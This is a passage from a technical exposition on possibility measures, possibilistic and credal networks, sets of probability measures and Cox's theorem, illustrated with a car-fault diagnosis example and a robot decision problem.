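Possibility measures run from 0 to 1, like probabilities, but they combine alternatives by taking the largest value, just as ranking functions take the smallest rank. The economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed a similar calculus of potential surprise in the 1950s. Zadeh introduced possibility measures in 1978 as an extension of fuzzy sets, and Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed them further. The two usual ways of conditioning them lead to two kinds of network, one that behaves like a κ-network and one that can lose much of the information in its own tables.

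### Possibility and necessity

A possibility measure is defined by assigning each world a value, with at least one world assigned 1. The possibility of an event is the value of its most possible world. A value of 0 rules the event out, and a value of 1 means that nothing counts against it. This is weaker than support, because at least one of U and ¬U always has possibility 1, and both can.

Support for an event appears in a second number, its *necessity*:

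N(U) = 1 − Poss(¬U).

The necessity of an event measures how certain it is, and equals one minus the possibility of its opposite. Suppose the car's owner gives a full tank possibility 1 and an empty tank 0.1. The necessity of a full tank is then 0.9, and that of an empty tank is 0. The necessity of "U and V" is the smaller of the two necessities. Someone who is certain of U and of V, each to degree 0.9, is therefore certain of both together to degree 0.9. Ranking functions similarly let a person who believes two things believe their conjunction.

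With these two numbers a person can express complete ignorance by giving every world possibility 1. Every event except ∅ is then fully possible, and no event except W has any necessity. A single probability measure cannot do this, because it must divide a total of 1 among the worlds. Martin, Singer and Williams (2025), in *Valid and efficient possibilistic structure learning in Gaussian linear regression*, explain the difference by treating the possibility of an event as an upper limit on its probability. The value 0.1 for an empty tank then allows any probability from 0 to 0.1. Giving every world the value 1 allows every probability measure, not only the one that treats all worlds as equally likely. Upper probabilities in general have no ⊕, as the two mechanics showed, but for those that come from a possibility measure, ⊕ is the maximum.

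### Two ways to condition

Learning V rules out every world outside V. If the highest value among the remaining worlds is below 1, it has to be raised to 1. Product-based conditioning raises all the remaining values in proportion, while min-based conditioning raises only the worlds with the highest value and leaves the others unchanged.

Suppose that a battery being flat has possibility 1/2, and its being flat beyond recharging has possibility 1/4. When the owner learns that the battery is flat, conditioning by division raises the possibility that it is beyond recharging to 1/2, while conditioning with min leaves it at 1/4.

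The choice depends on what the numbers mean. According to *Possibilistic Networks* (2016), one can interpret the scale numerically, which leads to division, or only as an order from less to more possible, which leads to min. If only the order matters, stretching the scale should simply stretch the result in the same way. For example, replacing 1/2 with 0.9 and leaving 1/4 alone keeps the order. The old answer from division, 1/2, should then become 0.9, but division gives 0.25/0.9, or about 0.28. Min gives 1/4 both times. Benferhat and Kreinovich (2016) prove that min-based conditioning is the only rule that satisfies six conditions, one of which is that the result behaves this way under every stretching that keeps the order. The survey *Possibility theory and its applications* adds that the ordinal version also has a foundation in decision theory, in the style of Leonard Savage's axioms for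 choice under uncertainty.

Each rule gives a different type of network, and in both types every row of a table must contain at least one 1. The possibility of a world is the product of its table entries in a product-based network, and the smallest of them in a min-based one.

### The car under both rules

To compare the two networks with the κ-network, we can set each table entry to 0.1 to the power of its rank.

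| Node | Parents' states | Possibility of "yes" | Possibility of "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, battery flat | none | 0.01 | 1 |
| F, tank empty | none | 0.1 | 1 |
| S, engine does not start | at least one fault | 1 | 0.01 |
| S, engine does not start | no fault | 0.01 | 1 |
| L, lights dead | B | 1 | 0.1 |
| L, lights dead | ¬B | 0.01 | 1 |

Multiplying powers of 0.1 adds their exponents, and the largest possibility has the smallest exponent, so the product-based network matches the ranks exactly. *Possibilistic logic bases and possibilistic graphs* (Benferhat, Dubois and colleagues 2013), a paper from 1999, describes the same correspondence with powers of 1/2. A product-based network also avoids the rounding that made the κ-network less accurate, because possibilities need not be whole-number powers of a fixed base, but it still takes a maximum where probability theory takes a sum.

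The min-based network agrees about the failed start. The most possible world with S has an empty tank, a sound battery and working lights, and its value is 0.1. No other world with S has more than 0.01. So the owner blames the tank. Then the lights turn out to be dead:

| Faults, with S and L | Product of the entries | Smallest entry |
|---|---|---|
| B, F | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| B, ¬F | 0.01 | 0.01 |
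| ¬B, F | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| ¬B, ¬F | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

With min, all four combinations of faults tie at 0.01, so conditioning raises all of them to 1.

| Event | Given S, product | Given S, min | Given S and L, product | Given S and L, min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery flat | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Battery sound | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Tank empty | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Tank full | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

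After two observations that together make a flat battery 89% probable, the owner with the min-based network knows nothing about either fault, because all four rows in the table of faults have the same minimum, 0.01. In the first two rows, this value is for the flat battery. In the other two, it is for the lights being dead despite a sound battery. The last row has a second 0.01, for the engine failing for no reason, but this doesn't change the minimum.

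Learning only that the lights are dead (L) has this effect. Every world with dead lights has the value 0.01, so learning L raises the possibility of an empty tank from 0.1 to 1. In the product-based network, that possibility stays at 0.1, as the graph requires.

### Why the tables do not come back

When we multiply the tables of an ordinary Bayesian network and then condition the result, we get the original tables back. Benferhat and colleagues show that this also holds for product-based possibility, but not for min-based possibility. With min, each entry comes back either unchanged or as 1.

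In the car example, three entries change when they are computed from the joint distribution, all of them conditional on a flat battery. The possibility that the lights work rises from 0.1 to 1, and the possibility that the engine starts rises from 0.01 to 1, whether the tank is empty or full. A flat battery itself has possibility 0.01, and the minimum of 0.01 and any entry of at least 0.01 is 0.01. The joint distribution would therefore be the same if the tables contained no information about the effects of a flat battery.

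This happens because a minimum cannot be undone. If a product is 0.001 and one factor is 0.01, the other factor must be 0.1. But if the minimum of two values is 0.01 and one of them is 0.01, the other could be anything from 0.01 to 1. Min-based conditioning chooses the largest possible value, 1.

Condition R2 in Halpern's theorem prevents this by requiring admissible pairs, which under min are the pairs (a, c) with a < c or a = 1. In the world with no fault, a failed start and dead lights, the lights' entry is 0.01, and the minimum of the other entries is also 0.01, because of the engine's entry. The pair (0.01, 0.01) is not admissible, so the car's tables fail R2. The joint distribution therefore gives dead lights possibility 1 when there is no fault and the car fails to start, Poss(L | ¬B, ¬F, S) = 1, although the lights' table gives 0.01 for a sound battery. The joint distribution also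 violates the graph, in which the lights do not depend on the engine once we know the state of the battery.

Tables that respect the restriction can work. In a network with only the battery and the lights, let a flat battery have possibility 0.1. Let the two exceptions, working lights given a flat battery and dead lights given a sound one, each have possibility 0.01. Each entry below 1 in the lights' table is then below the possibility of the battery's state, so every pair is admissible and conditioning recovers each entry. Observing dead lights raises the possibility of a flat battery to 1 and lowers that of a sound one to 0.01, as it should. Halpern's theorem covers this network because the restricted law, Alg4, requires cancellation only for admissible pairs.

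In longer networks R2 is not quite enough for min. Suppose that a passer-by rings the owner's doorbell on seeing dead lights, and that exceptions to this rule have possibility 0.001. All the pairs are admissible when multiplied from the last node to the first. Once we know that the lights are dead, the doorbell should have no bearing on the battery. But if nobody rings, the possibility of a sound battery rises from 0.01 to 1. This happens because the minimum is 0.001 whether the battery is sound or dead, so the difference between the two cases is lost. The theorem holds for min if the products are admissible with their factors in either order. But then no world can have more than one entry below 1, which severely limits what the tables can contain.

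### Independence that runs one way

Once we know that the lights are dead, learning the state of the battery does not change the possibility that someone rings the doorbell, but learning that someone rings does change the possibilities for the battery. A battery that may be beyond recharging gives a simpler example of this asymmetry, using the values from Friedman and Halpern's example of one event inside another. When we condition with min, learning that the battery is flat leaves the possibility of "beyond recharging" at 1/4, but learning that it is beyond recharging raises the possibility of "flat" from 1/2 to 1. When we condition by division, both values change, so the asymmetry disappears.

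Fonck's 1994 paper *Conditional Independence in Possibility Theory* (Fonck, 2013) therefore requires irrelevance in both directions, as Halpern later did for plausibility measures in general. It proves that under min, X and Y are independent given Z exactly when two conditions hold for all values x, y and z. The first, called noninteraction, is that the possibility of x, y and z together equals the smaller of the possibilities of "x and z" and "y and z". The second is that the larger of those two possibilities equals the possibility of z, which means that at least one of x and y must be fully possible given z.

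The second condition is very restrictive. An empty tank has possibility 0.1 and a flat battery 0.01, so neither is fully possible, and the two faults cannot be independent. They could be independent only if the owner were completely ignorant about one of them. Similarly, the engine and the lights are independent given a flat battery only if both outcomes are fully possible for one of them, and then a flat battery has no predictable effect on it.

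Fonck also finds that independence satisfies the four semi-graphoid rules and intersection under both min and product, whereas noninteraction satisfies only the semi-graphoid rules. Noninteraction violates intersection in the earlier example of a voltmeter that reads low exactly when the battery is flat, provided that the lights also fail exactly then and both battery states are fully possible. Independence does not violate intersection here because Fonck assigns possibility 1 to everything given an impossible condition, such as a low voltmeter reading with a sound battery. If all possibility values are above 0, the two relations are equivalent under product but not under min.

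A third rule in Fonck's comparison, based on a logic of Jan Łukasiewicz, sets the value of U given V to Poss(U ∩ V) − Poss(V) + 1. Under this rule, independence and noninteraction always coincide. But if a flat battery has possibility 0.4, then "the battery is not flat" has possibility 0 − 0.4 + 1 = 0.6 even after someone has found it flat. Fonck advises anyone who objects to this result against using the rule. *Conditional Independence and Markov Properties in Possibility Theory* (Vejnarová, 2013) covers a family of operations that can serve as ⊗, including min and multiplication. It shows that the four rules hold throughout this family, but that intersection and the link between independence and factorisation need extra assumptions.

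Min-based networks usually rely on noninteraction. Benferhat and colleagues prove that in the joint distribution of such a network, no variable interacts with its non-descendants, given the variable's parents. Noninteraction under min obeys the four rules, so d-separation also works for it. The graph means less, however, because learning about one variable can still change beliefs about another that does not interact with it. In the car network, the tank and the battery do not interact, since the possibility of both faults is min(0.1, 0.01) = 0.01. Yet discovering a flat battery still removes all the owner's confidence that there is fuel in the tank.

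### What an order can decide

The case for min is that people often know only which of two things is more possible. A mechanic who cannot defend the number 0.01 may still be sure that a flat battery is less possible than an empty tank. With min, only the order of the numbers affects the conclusions. Calculations with min also never produce a new value, so a scale with a few labels, such as "impossible", "very surprising", "surprising" and "normal", is enough, whereas multiplication soon produces values that are not on the scale.

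But the mechanic has to compare entries from different tables. In the car example, the min-based diagnosis depends on whether a flat battery is more or less possible than dead lights with a sound battery. Both had the value 0.01, which produced the tie. If we lower the entry for the lights to 0.005, the min-based network implies, given S and L, that the battery is flat, and leaves open whether the tank is empty. If we raise it to 0.02, the network implies that the tank is empty and the battery is sound. In the product-based network, a flat battery remains the most possible cause in both cases. The flat-battery world has the value 0.01, while an empty tank combined with dead lights and a sound battery has 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 or 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002.

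Ranking possibilities is easier than assigning them numbers, but a min-based network depends heavily on fine distinctions in the ranking. Under min, no number of moderate surprises outweighs a large one. This may be acceptable where one serious objection settles a question, but it suits diagnosis poorly, because a fault usually stands out by accounting for several symptoms at once.

### Computing with min-based networks

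Min also has a computational advantage, because a min-based network translates directly into logic. Benferhat and colleagues turn each table entry below 1 into one sentence with a degree of certainty. For example, the possibility of 0.01 for dead lights with a battery that isn't flat becomes "the lights work or the battery is flat", with certainty 0.99. The possibility of a world is then 1 minus the highest certainty among the sentences it violates. Product-based networks need additional sentences to record that a world violating two sentences is less possible than a world violating only one of them. In an example with five variables, min needs 6 sentences and the product needs 13.

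This translation also explains the car's behaviour. Two sentences with certainty 0.99, "the battery is sound" and "the lights work or the battery is flat", together contradict the evidence that the lights are dead. Because the evidence conflicts with the strongest sentences as a group, the method drops all of them and every weaker sentence. The belief that the tank has fuel has certainty 0.9, so it is dropped too, although the dead lights are not evidence against it.

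Ayachi, Ben Amor and colleagues (2012), in *Compiling Possibilistic Networks*, use the translation to answer questions quickly. They consider three ways to compile a min-based network into a circuit of the decomposable kind described earlier. Two of them adapt methods for probability and replace sums and products with maximums and minimums. The third one starts from the weighted sentences and works as follows:

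1. Add to each sentence an "or" with a switch, using one switch for each distinct degree of certainty. Turning a switch off puts all the sentences of that degree into force.
2. Compile the result once, using any existing compiler for ordinary logic.
3. To find the possibility of x given some evidence, turn the switches off one at a time, from the highest certainty down.
4. If a group of sentences would contradict the evidence, stop and return 1. If the group rules out x, return 1 minus its degree.

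The car needs two switches, for 0.99 and 0.9. After a failed start, the first group is consistent with the evidence and rules out a full tank, so a full tank has possibility 0.01. Once the lights turn out to be dead, the first group contradicts the evidence and the method returns 1 for everything.

Ayachi and colleagues compared the third method with one of the other two on 100 random networks of 10 to 50 nodes. The third method needed fewer variables and clauses and produced smaller circuits. The gain comes from using one new variable per distinct degree, instead of one per table entry and one per state of each variable. Ayachi and colleagues did not compare running times, and they left a comparison with the standard method of passing messages in a tree for later work.

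### Statistics and neural networks

In recent work, Martin and colleagues use possibility measures, without a network, to decide which explanatory variables belong in a regression. Standard statistical methods often answer this question without a reliable measure of uncertainty. A Bayesian analysis needs prior probabilities even when nobody has the information to justify them, and the resulting probabilities need not match long-run frequencies. Martin and colleagues' approach can start from ignorance by giving every candidate model possibility 1, then add only the prior information the analyst has, such as that simple models are more plausible than complex ones.

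The basic construction first scores each candidate by how well it fits the data compared with the best-fitting candidate. The candidate's possibility is then the probability that new data would give it a score at least as low if it were true. Suppose a coin lands heads five times in a row. For a fair coin, only five heads or five tails would give a score this low, so the possibility that the coin is fair is 2/32 = 0.0625.

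The true candidate gets a possibility of 0.05 or less in at most 5% of data sets, whichever candidate is true. The candidates with possibilities above 0.05 therefore form a set that contains the truth at least 95% of the time. Martin and colleagues prove that a version of this guarantee still holds when partial prior information is added. For a question about only one feature of the candidates, they take the maximum over everything else, where a Bayesian would add or integrate. This use of possibility therefore needs the counterpart of ⊕ but neither form of conditioning.

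Baaj and Marquis (2025), in *Π-NeSy*, combine a neural network with rules that use min and max. In their running example, the system decides whether two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, are the same. The neural network gives probabilities for each image, such as 0.9 for "0" and 0.1 for "1", and a standard transformation turns them into the possibilities 1 and 0.1. A rule "if p then q" has two parameters, r = Poss(¬q | p) and s = Poss(q | ¬p), which express how far one can trust the rule and its converse. The possibility of the conclusion is

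Poss(q) = max(Poss(p), min(s, Poss(¬p))),

a counterpart of the law of total probability. If two conclusions tie for the highest possibility, the system gives no answer.

A set of such rules can be written as a matrix, and inference multiplies a vector by it, using min in place of products and max in place of sums. This takes about as much work as ordinary matrix multiplication, whereas exact inference in comparable probabilistic systems can be infeasible, so those systems often approximate. Because min and max do not suit the usual gradient-based training, Baaj and Marquis train the neural network first and then find the rule parameters by solving equations in min and max. If noisy data make the equations inconsistent, they solve the nearest consistent system instead. They report that the approach compares well with leading systems of its kind in tests on adding handwritten numbers and checking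 handwritten Sudoku puzzles.

This speed has the drawback already seen in the car example. A reading of a Sudoku puzzle that misreads two digits is exactly as possible as one that makes only the less plausible of those two errors. This may matter little for recognising digits, because the neural network usually rates one digit clearly above the others for each image and the system needs only the best overall reading.

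## Sets of probability measures

Ranks and possibilities are coarser than probabilities. A set of probability measures keeps ordinary probabilities but allows several assignments of them at once. It can represent the uncertainty of the mechanic who puts the chance of a flat battery between 0.005 and 0.03, or the differing estimates of mechanics in the same garage.

### Why one measure may not be enough

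A single probability measure requires a precise probability for every event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) asks what probability to give to a rise of more than four degrees in the Earth's mean surface temperature by 2080. It is hard to explain why the answer should be 0.75 rather than 0.7497.

Small differences of this kind can change which action is best. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) describes a robot that falls down a flight of stairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. A fall of ten feet breaks one cupcake, which the client will tolerate, and a fall of fifteen feet breaks ten, which the client will not. Continuing is worth 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are, and going back for new cupcakes is worth 0. The robot can also count the broken cupcakes before choosing, which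 reduces the value of the outcome by 4,999. If both heights are equally probable, counting is best by a margin of 1. Going back is best if the fifteen-foot fall has probability 0.51, and continuing is best if the ten-foot fall does. No evidence about the stairs favours any of these three probabilities.

People also make choices that no single measure fits. In a problem due to Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they maximise expected value, the first choice implies that red is more probable than blue, and the second implies that it is less probable. Suppose instead that they use a set of measures, one for each possible mixture of marbles. Red has probability 1/3 under every measure, while blue ranges from 0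 to 2/3. "Blue or yellow" has probability 2/3 under every measure, while "red or yellow" ranges from 1/3 to 1. Someone who judges each bet by its worst case will therefore make both choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a rival explanation, in which people suspect that whoever offers the bet can manipulate the odds.

### Lists instead of ranges

Halpern assigns each event a list of its probabilities, one from each measure in the set. Unlike lower and upper probabilities, these lists have a ⊕, because adding the lists of two disjoint events entry by entry gives the list of their union. In Ellsberg's urn, each list has 61 entries. The entries for blue rise from 0 to 60/90 while those for yellow fall from 60/90 to 0, and each pair adds up to 2/3, the probability of drawing blue or yellow.

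One list of probabilities is at most as high as another if each entry is at most as high as the corresponding entry in the other list. The ranges alone may not reveal this ordering. Suppose three mechanics give U the probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and V the probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Both sets of probabilities range from 0.1 to 0.5, but the lists show that no mechanic finds U more probable than V, and one finds it less probable.

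Lists also restore coherence (CPl5). In the earlier example with worlds a, b and c, the lower probabilities of a and b were tied at 0 until someone learned that c was false. The lists (0, 2/3) and (0, 1/3) rank a above b from the start, and conditioning preserves the order.

Once someone learns "not c", the measure that made c certain has no conditional probabilities, so its entries become stars, giving (∗, 2/3) and (∗, 1/3). Since the axioms allow only one bottom and one top, Halpern counts every list of 0s and stars as ⊥ and every list of 1s and stars as ⊤. Multiplication also needs the rule ∗ × 0 = 0 to distribute over addition. Suppose three mechanics give a flat battery the probabilities (0.2, 0, 0.1) and, given a flat battery, dead lights and working lights each have the value (0.5, ∗, 0.5). Each product is (0.1, 0, 0.05), and their sum is (0.2, 0, 0.1). Adding before multiplying gives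 (1, ∗, 1), which is ⊤, and ⊤ ⊗ (0.2, 0, 0.1) is also (0.2, 0, 0.1). If ∗ × 0 were a star, the first calculation would instead give (0.2, ∗, 0.1).

In a network with lists of probabilities, each position in the lists gives an ordinary Bayesian network, and all of these networks share one graph. Suppose an optimist gives a flat battery probability 0.005 and an empty tank 0.05, while a pessimist gives them 0.03 and 0.2. Both accept the car's other two tables. If the car fails to start and its lights are dead, the probability of an empty tank is (0.142, 0.253), with the optimist's value first. Each value takes one ordinary calculation.

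### Mixing measures

Many authors require the set to be *convex*, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Halpern does not, because mixing can destroy independence. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.1 or 0.9, and two tosses are independent under each measure. Two heads have probability 0.01 under one measure and 0.81 under the other, so an equal mixture gives 0.41. The mixture gives heads on each toss probability 0.5, so independence would require 0.25. Under the mixture, seeing one head raises the probability of another from 0.5 to 0.82.

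The argument for using convex sets is that adding mixtures does not change the worst or best expected value of any bet, since a mixture's expected value lies between those of the measures in it. Inés Couso, Serafín Moral and Peter Walley argued on such grounds that a set and its *convex hull*, the set with all mixtures added, are behaviourally equivalent. Halpern replies that they may still differ in their independencies.

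### Credal networks

A *credal network* attaches a convex set of probability distributions, or *credal set*, to each row of each table. For a yes-or-no variable, this is just a range. The ranges in different tables are usually separate, so any value from one can go with any value from another. Suppose the car's network has the range 0.005 to 0.03 for a flat battery and 0.05 to 0.2 for an empty tank. The extreme values combine into four Bayesian networks:

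| P(B) | P(F) | P(F given S, L) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.142 |
| 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.253 |
| 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.440 |
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.067 |

The first two rows show the optimist and the pessimist. The credal network also includes combinations that neither of them holds, so its range for an empty tank, 0.067 to 0.440, is much wider than theirs.

Different notions of independence give different joint sets. Under *complete independence*, every measure in the set must satisfy the graph's independencies, so the joint set consists of all Bayesian networks whose table entries lie in the ranges. Under *strong independence*, the more common choice, the joint set is the convex hull of these networks, and only the measures that are not mixtures of others must satisfy the independencies. *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* prefers the first set because its meaning is clearer, but notes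 that both sets give the same bounds for most quantities of interest.

Both notions fit cases where one Bayesian network is correct but its exact probabilities are unknown. De Cooman, Hermans and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Irrelevance in Credal Nets*, object that an expert's beliefs may be inherently imprecise. They use Walley's weaker notion of *epistemic irrelevance*. X is epistemically irrelevant to Y if learning X leaves the set of probabilities for Y unchanged, even if it changes the probabilities under individual measures.

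An example in *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2013) amounts to finding the lowest probability that two coins match when each lands heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5. Under strong independence, the minimum is 1/2. If each coin is only epistemically irrelevant to the other, the minimum falls to 5/11. A measure that gives two heads probability 2/11 and each of the other three outcomes 3/11 attains this minimum, since a match then has probability 2/11 + 3/11. This measure makes the coins dependent, but the set includes it because each coin lands heads with probability 0.4 given heads on the other and 0.5 given tails, and both values are within the range.

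Epistemic irrelevance can also hold in only one direction. Suppose a mechanic gives an empty tank a probability of exactly 0.1 and a flat battery a probability between 0.005 and 0.03, whether or not the tank is empty. The tank is then irrelevant to the battery. But the mechanic's set includes a measure under which a flat battery has probability 0.03 if the tank is empty and 0.005 if it is not. Under this measure, finding a flat battery raises the probability of an empty tank to 0.003 / 0.0075 = 0.4. Under the measure with the two values swapped, it lowers the probability to 0.018. The battery is therefore relevant to the tank, because finding it flat changes the probability of an empty tank from exactly 0.1 to a range from 0.018 to 0.4.

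*Epistemic independence* requires irrelevance in both directions. Here it would force the probability of an empty tank to stay at 0.1 whatever the state of the battery, so the tank and the battery would be independent under every measure.

| Notion | What must not change | Symmetric | Joint set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete independence | each measure's probabilities | yes, if no condition has probability 0 | all Bayesian networks within the ranges |
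| Strong independence | the same, for measures that are not mixtures of others | yes | those networks and their mixtures |
| Epistemic irrelevance | the set of probabilities for Y when one learns X | no | all measures that keep each node within its range, whatever the states of its non-descendants |
| Epistemic independence | that set, and also the set for X when one learns Y | yes | the largest set that meets both conditions |

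*Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* defends the asymmetry of epistemic irrelevance. Suppose that smoking affects lung cancer, which affects the result of a medical test. Once we know whether the person has cancer, the graph makes smoking irrelevant to the test, but it does not make the test irrelevant to smoking. In an ordinary Bayesian network, reversing both arrows gives the same independencies, although people who build networks feel that it changes the meaning. Under epistemic irrelevance, reversing the arrows does change the meaning, so AD-separation, which takes direction into account, replaces d-separation.

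### How hard the bounds are to compute

A credal network with 100 separate ranges has 2^100 combinations of extreme values, so listing them all, as in the table above, soon becomes impossible as networks grow. Mauá and colleagues combine their own results with earlier ones to show when faster methods exist. In the table below, "polynomial" means that the time needed grows no faster than a power of the network's size.

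| Network | Strong independence | Epistemic irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov chain, query about the last state | polynomial | polynomial |
| Tree (each node has at most one parent) | NP-hard | polynomial |
| Polytree (at most one route between any two nodes) | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Any graph | NP^PP-hard | NP^PP-hard |

The earlier problem of finding the most probable combination of faults while summing over the lights is in NP^PP. Computing a lower probability is similar, because the program must find the table entries that minimise a sum over worlds.

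In trees, inference is easier under epistemic irrelevance than under strong independence. Strong independence requires a program to pick one value from each range and use it throughout the sum, whereas epistemic irrelevance lets the choice differ for each state of a node's non-descendants. The program can therefore move the minimum inside the sum and minimise at each node separately. De Cooman and colleagues use this to build a message-passing algorithm whose running time is linear in the number of nodes. They applied it to recognising handwritten characters, with encouraging results.

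The hardness proof for polytrees starts from the *partition problem*, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

1. For each number, create a yes-or-no variable with no parents and the full range from 0 to 1. At the extremes the variable is certainly "yes" or certainly "no", which puts the number in group A or group B.
2. Add a chain of variables with three states, each of which starts with probability 1/3. At each step, the next number multiplies the probability of state 1 by 2^(−v) if it is in group A, or that of state 2 if it is in group B. Here v is the number divided by half the total. State 3 receives the probability that is lost.
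3. At the end, states 1 and 2 together have probability (2^(−a) + 2^(−b)) / 3, where a and b are the sums of v in the two groups. Since a + b = 2, this reaches its minimum of 1/3 only when a = b = 1.

Splitting the numbers 1, 2 and 3 into {3} and {1, 2} gives 1/3, whereas splitting them into {2} and {1, 3} gives 0.342. A fast algorithm for computing the lower probability would therefore solve the partition problem quickly. The proof also covers epistemic irrelevance, because both notions give the same bounds when all the imprecision lies in nodes without parents and there is no evidence.

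Some cases are easier. Under strong independence, the 2U algorithm is fast on polytrees of binary variables, such as the car's network. Efficient approximations also exist for networks of limited treewidth whose variables have few states. *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* shows how to split some problems on graphs that are not trees into smaller ones. *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions* (2025) studies inference on chains, where the aim is to compute bounds that may be too wide but should not be too narrow.

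*Credal Valuation Networks for Machine Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (Ristic, Benavoli and Arulampalam, 2022) instead treats credal sets as valuations. Each valuation gives every outcome a lower and an upper probability, which takes only twice as many numbers as an ordinary table, and represents all measures within these ranges. Combination and marginalisation are defined so that the axioms for calculating piece by piece hold. The two mechanics' measures, which both give "u1 or u2" a probability of 0.4, would be replaced with a set in which that probability can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6.

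### Sets that do not learn

Halpern reports an objection that Walley raised to the lists. Suppose that a coin lands heads with probability either 0.99 or 0.01, and that the first toss lands heads. Almost everyone would then expect heads on the second toss. But the tosses are independent under each measure, so the list for heads on the next toss stays (0.99, 0.01) no matter how many heads have come up. Halpern concedes that the representation "does not enable learning" in such a case.

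The lists do allow learning when a measure gives the evidence probability 0. Suppose a coin is either double-headed or double-tailed. Heads on the second toss has the value (1, 0) at first and (1, ∗), or ⊤, after a first head. The tosses are therefore dependent under Halpern's definition, but not under noninteraction, which requires only independence under each measure. If the second measure instead gives heads a probability of one in a million, the tosses are independent under both definitions, and after a first head the nearly refuted measure still counts as much as the other one.

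Convexity does not solve the problem, although observing a head does raise the probability of another under each mixture of the two measures. Under the equal mixture, for example, a first head raises the probability of a second from 0.5 to 0.98. But the convex hull also contains mixtures that give the 0.99 measure an arbitrarily small share. After ten heads, a mixture that began with a share of 10^−30 still gives the next head a probability of about 0.01, so the range remains 0.01 to 0.99. The same happens in a credal network with a node for the type of coin, whose probability ranges from 0 to 1, and arrows from that node to both tosses.

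Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. It is a particular difficulty for the view, discussed by Vallinder in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, that a person's set should include every measure compatible with the evidence, because no evidence excludes any of the mixtures before the first toss. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that inertia does not affect a large class of sets. For example, if the shares of the 0.99 measure run only from 0.1 to 0.9, the probability of heads ranges from 0.108 to 0.892 before the first toss and from 0.908 to 0.989 after one head. These limits are difficult to justify, however. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the resulting dilemma for *evidentialists*, who hold that beliefs should reflect only the evidence. Something other than the evidence must have excluded a share of 0.05, for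 instance.

### Weighting the measures

Halpern and Leung keep all the measures but give each a weight between 0 and 1. All weights can start at 1 if nothing favours any measure. When evidence E arrives, each measure is conditioned on E, and its weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to E. The weights are then rescaled so that the largest is 1. If two equally weighted measures give heads probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, then after one head the first has weight 1 and the second has weight 0.01 / 0.99 = 0.0101. After ten heads, the second weight is about 10^−20.

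The rule applies product-based conditioning for possibility measures to the probability measures themselves. *Weighted regret-based likelihood* (2013) notes that Moral had a similar idea in 1992. The weights need not add up to 1, so infinitely many hypotheses can all start with weight 1, whereas no probability measure gives equal probability to every hypothesis in an infinite list. The lists already contain the information needed to find the new weights. The value of a first head is (0.99, 0.01), and dividing it by its largest entry gives those weights. Conditioning each entry separately discards this information.

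The robot example shows how weights affect a decision. Suppose a passer-by reports that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. This has probability 0.9 if one cupcake is broken and 0.347 if ten are, so the second hypothesis now has weight 0.385. Without weights the report would change nothing, because each measure would still assign probability 1 to its own number of broken cupcakes. To choose an action, Halpern and Leung use *regret*, the amount by which an outcome falls short of the best one available in the same circumstances. For each action, they multiply the expected regret under each measure by that measure's weight and take the largest result. They then choose the action for which this result is smallest.

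| Action | Regret, one broken | Regret, ten broken | Largest, weights 1 and 1 | Largest, weights 1 and 0.385 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3,855 |
| Go back | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Count first | 4,999 | 4,999 | 4,999 | 4,999 |

Counting is best before the report, and continuing is best after it.

The order in which evidence arrives does not affect the weights. If one measure generates all the observations, the weights of the measures closest to it almost surely tend to 1 and the others to 0. But if someone picks a new coin for each toss, a head is no evidence about the next coin, and Halpern and Leung warn against updating the weights in this way. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) therefore also considers keeping the weights fixed. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed keeping only the measures whose relative likelihood exceeds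 some threshold. This also leads to learning, but the choice of threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

Weights also change which graphs are correct. The optimist and the pessimist both regard the tank and the battery as independent. But if the owner finds the tank empty, the optimist's weight falls to 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25, so the pessimist's higher probability for a flat battery counts for more. With weights, the tank is therefore evidence about the battery, and the car's graph needs either an arrow between them or a common parent, such as how well the owner looks after the car.

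## Whether the requirements lead back to probability

Ranks, possibilities and lists of probabilities each have their own ⊕ and ⊗. In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox published an argument that seems to rule out all three. He held that anyone who measures belief with numbers and combines those numbers consistently is already using probabilities, perhaps on an unfamiliar scale.

### Cox's theorem

Cox considers a function that gives every event U a value Pl(U | V) for every condition V except ∅. Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, states the main requirements:

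- Every value is a real number.
- Some function ⊗ gives the value of "U and V" from the value of U given V and the value of V. This is the product law, Alg2.
- Some function, written neg here, gives the value of "not U" from the value of U: Pl(¬U | V) = neg(Pl(U | V)).

Probability meets these requirements with multiplication as ⊗ and neg(x) = 1 − x. Cox assumed neither formula, only that both functions are smooth. Later versions assume instead that ⊗ is continuous and strictly increasing (raising either input raises the result, unless the other input is ⊥) and that neg is decreasing. The conclusion is that some rescaling turns Pl into a probability measure. For example, if a person always reports the square of a probability, then neg(x) = (1 − √x)², and taking square roots recovers the probabilities.

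The proof has four steps:

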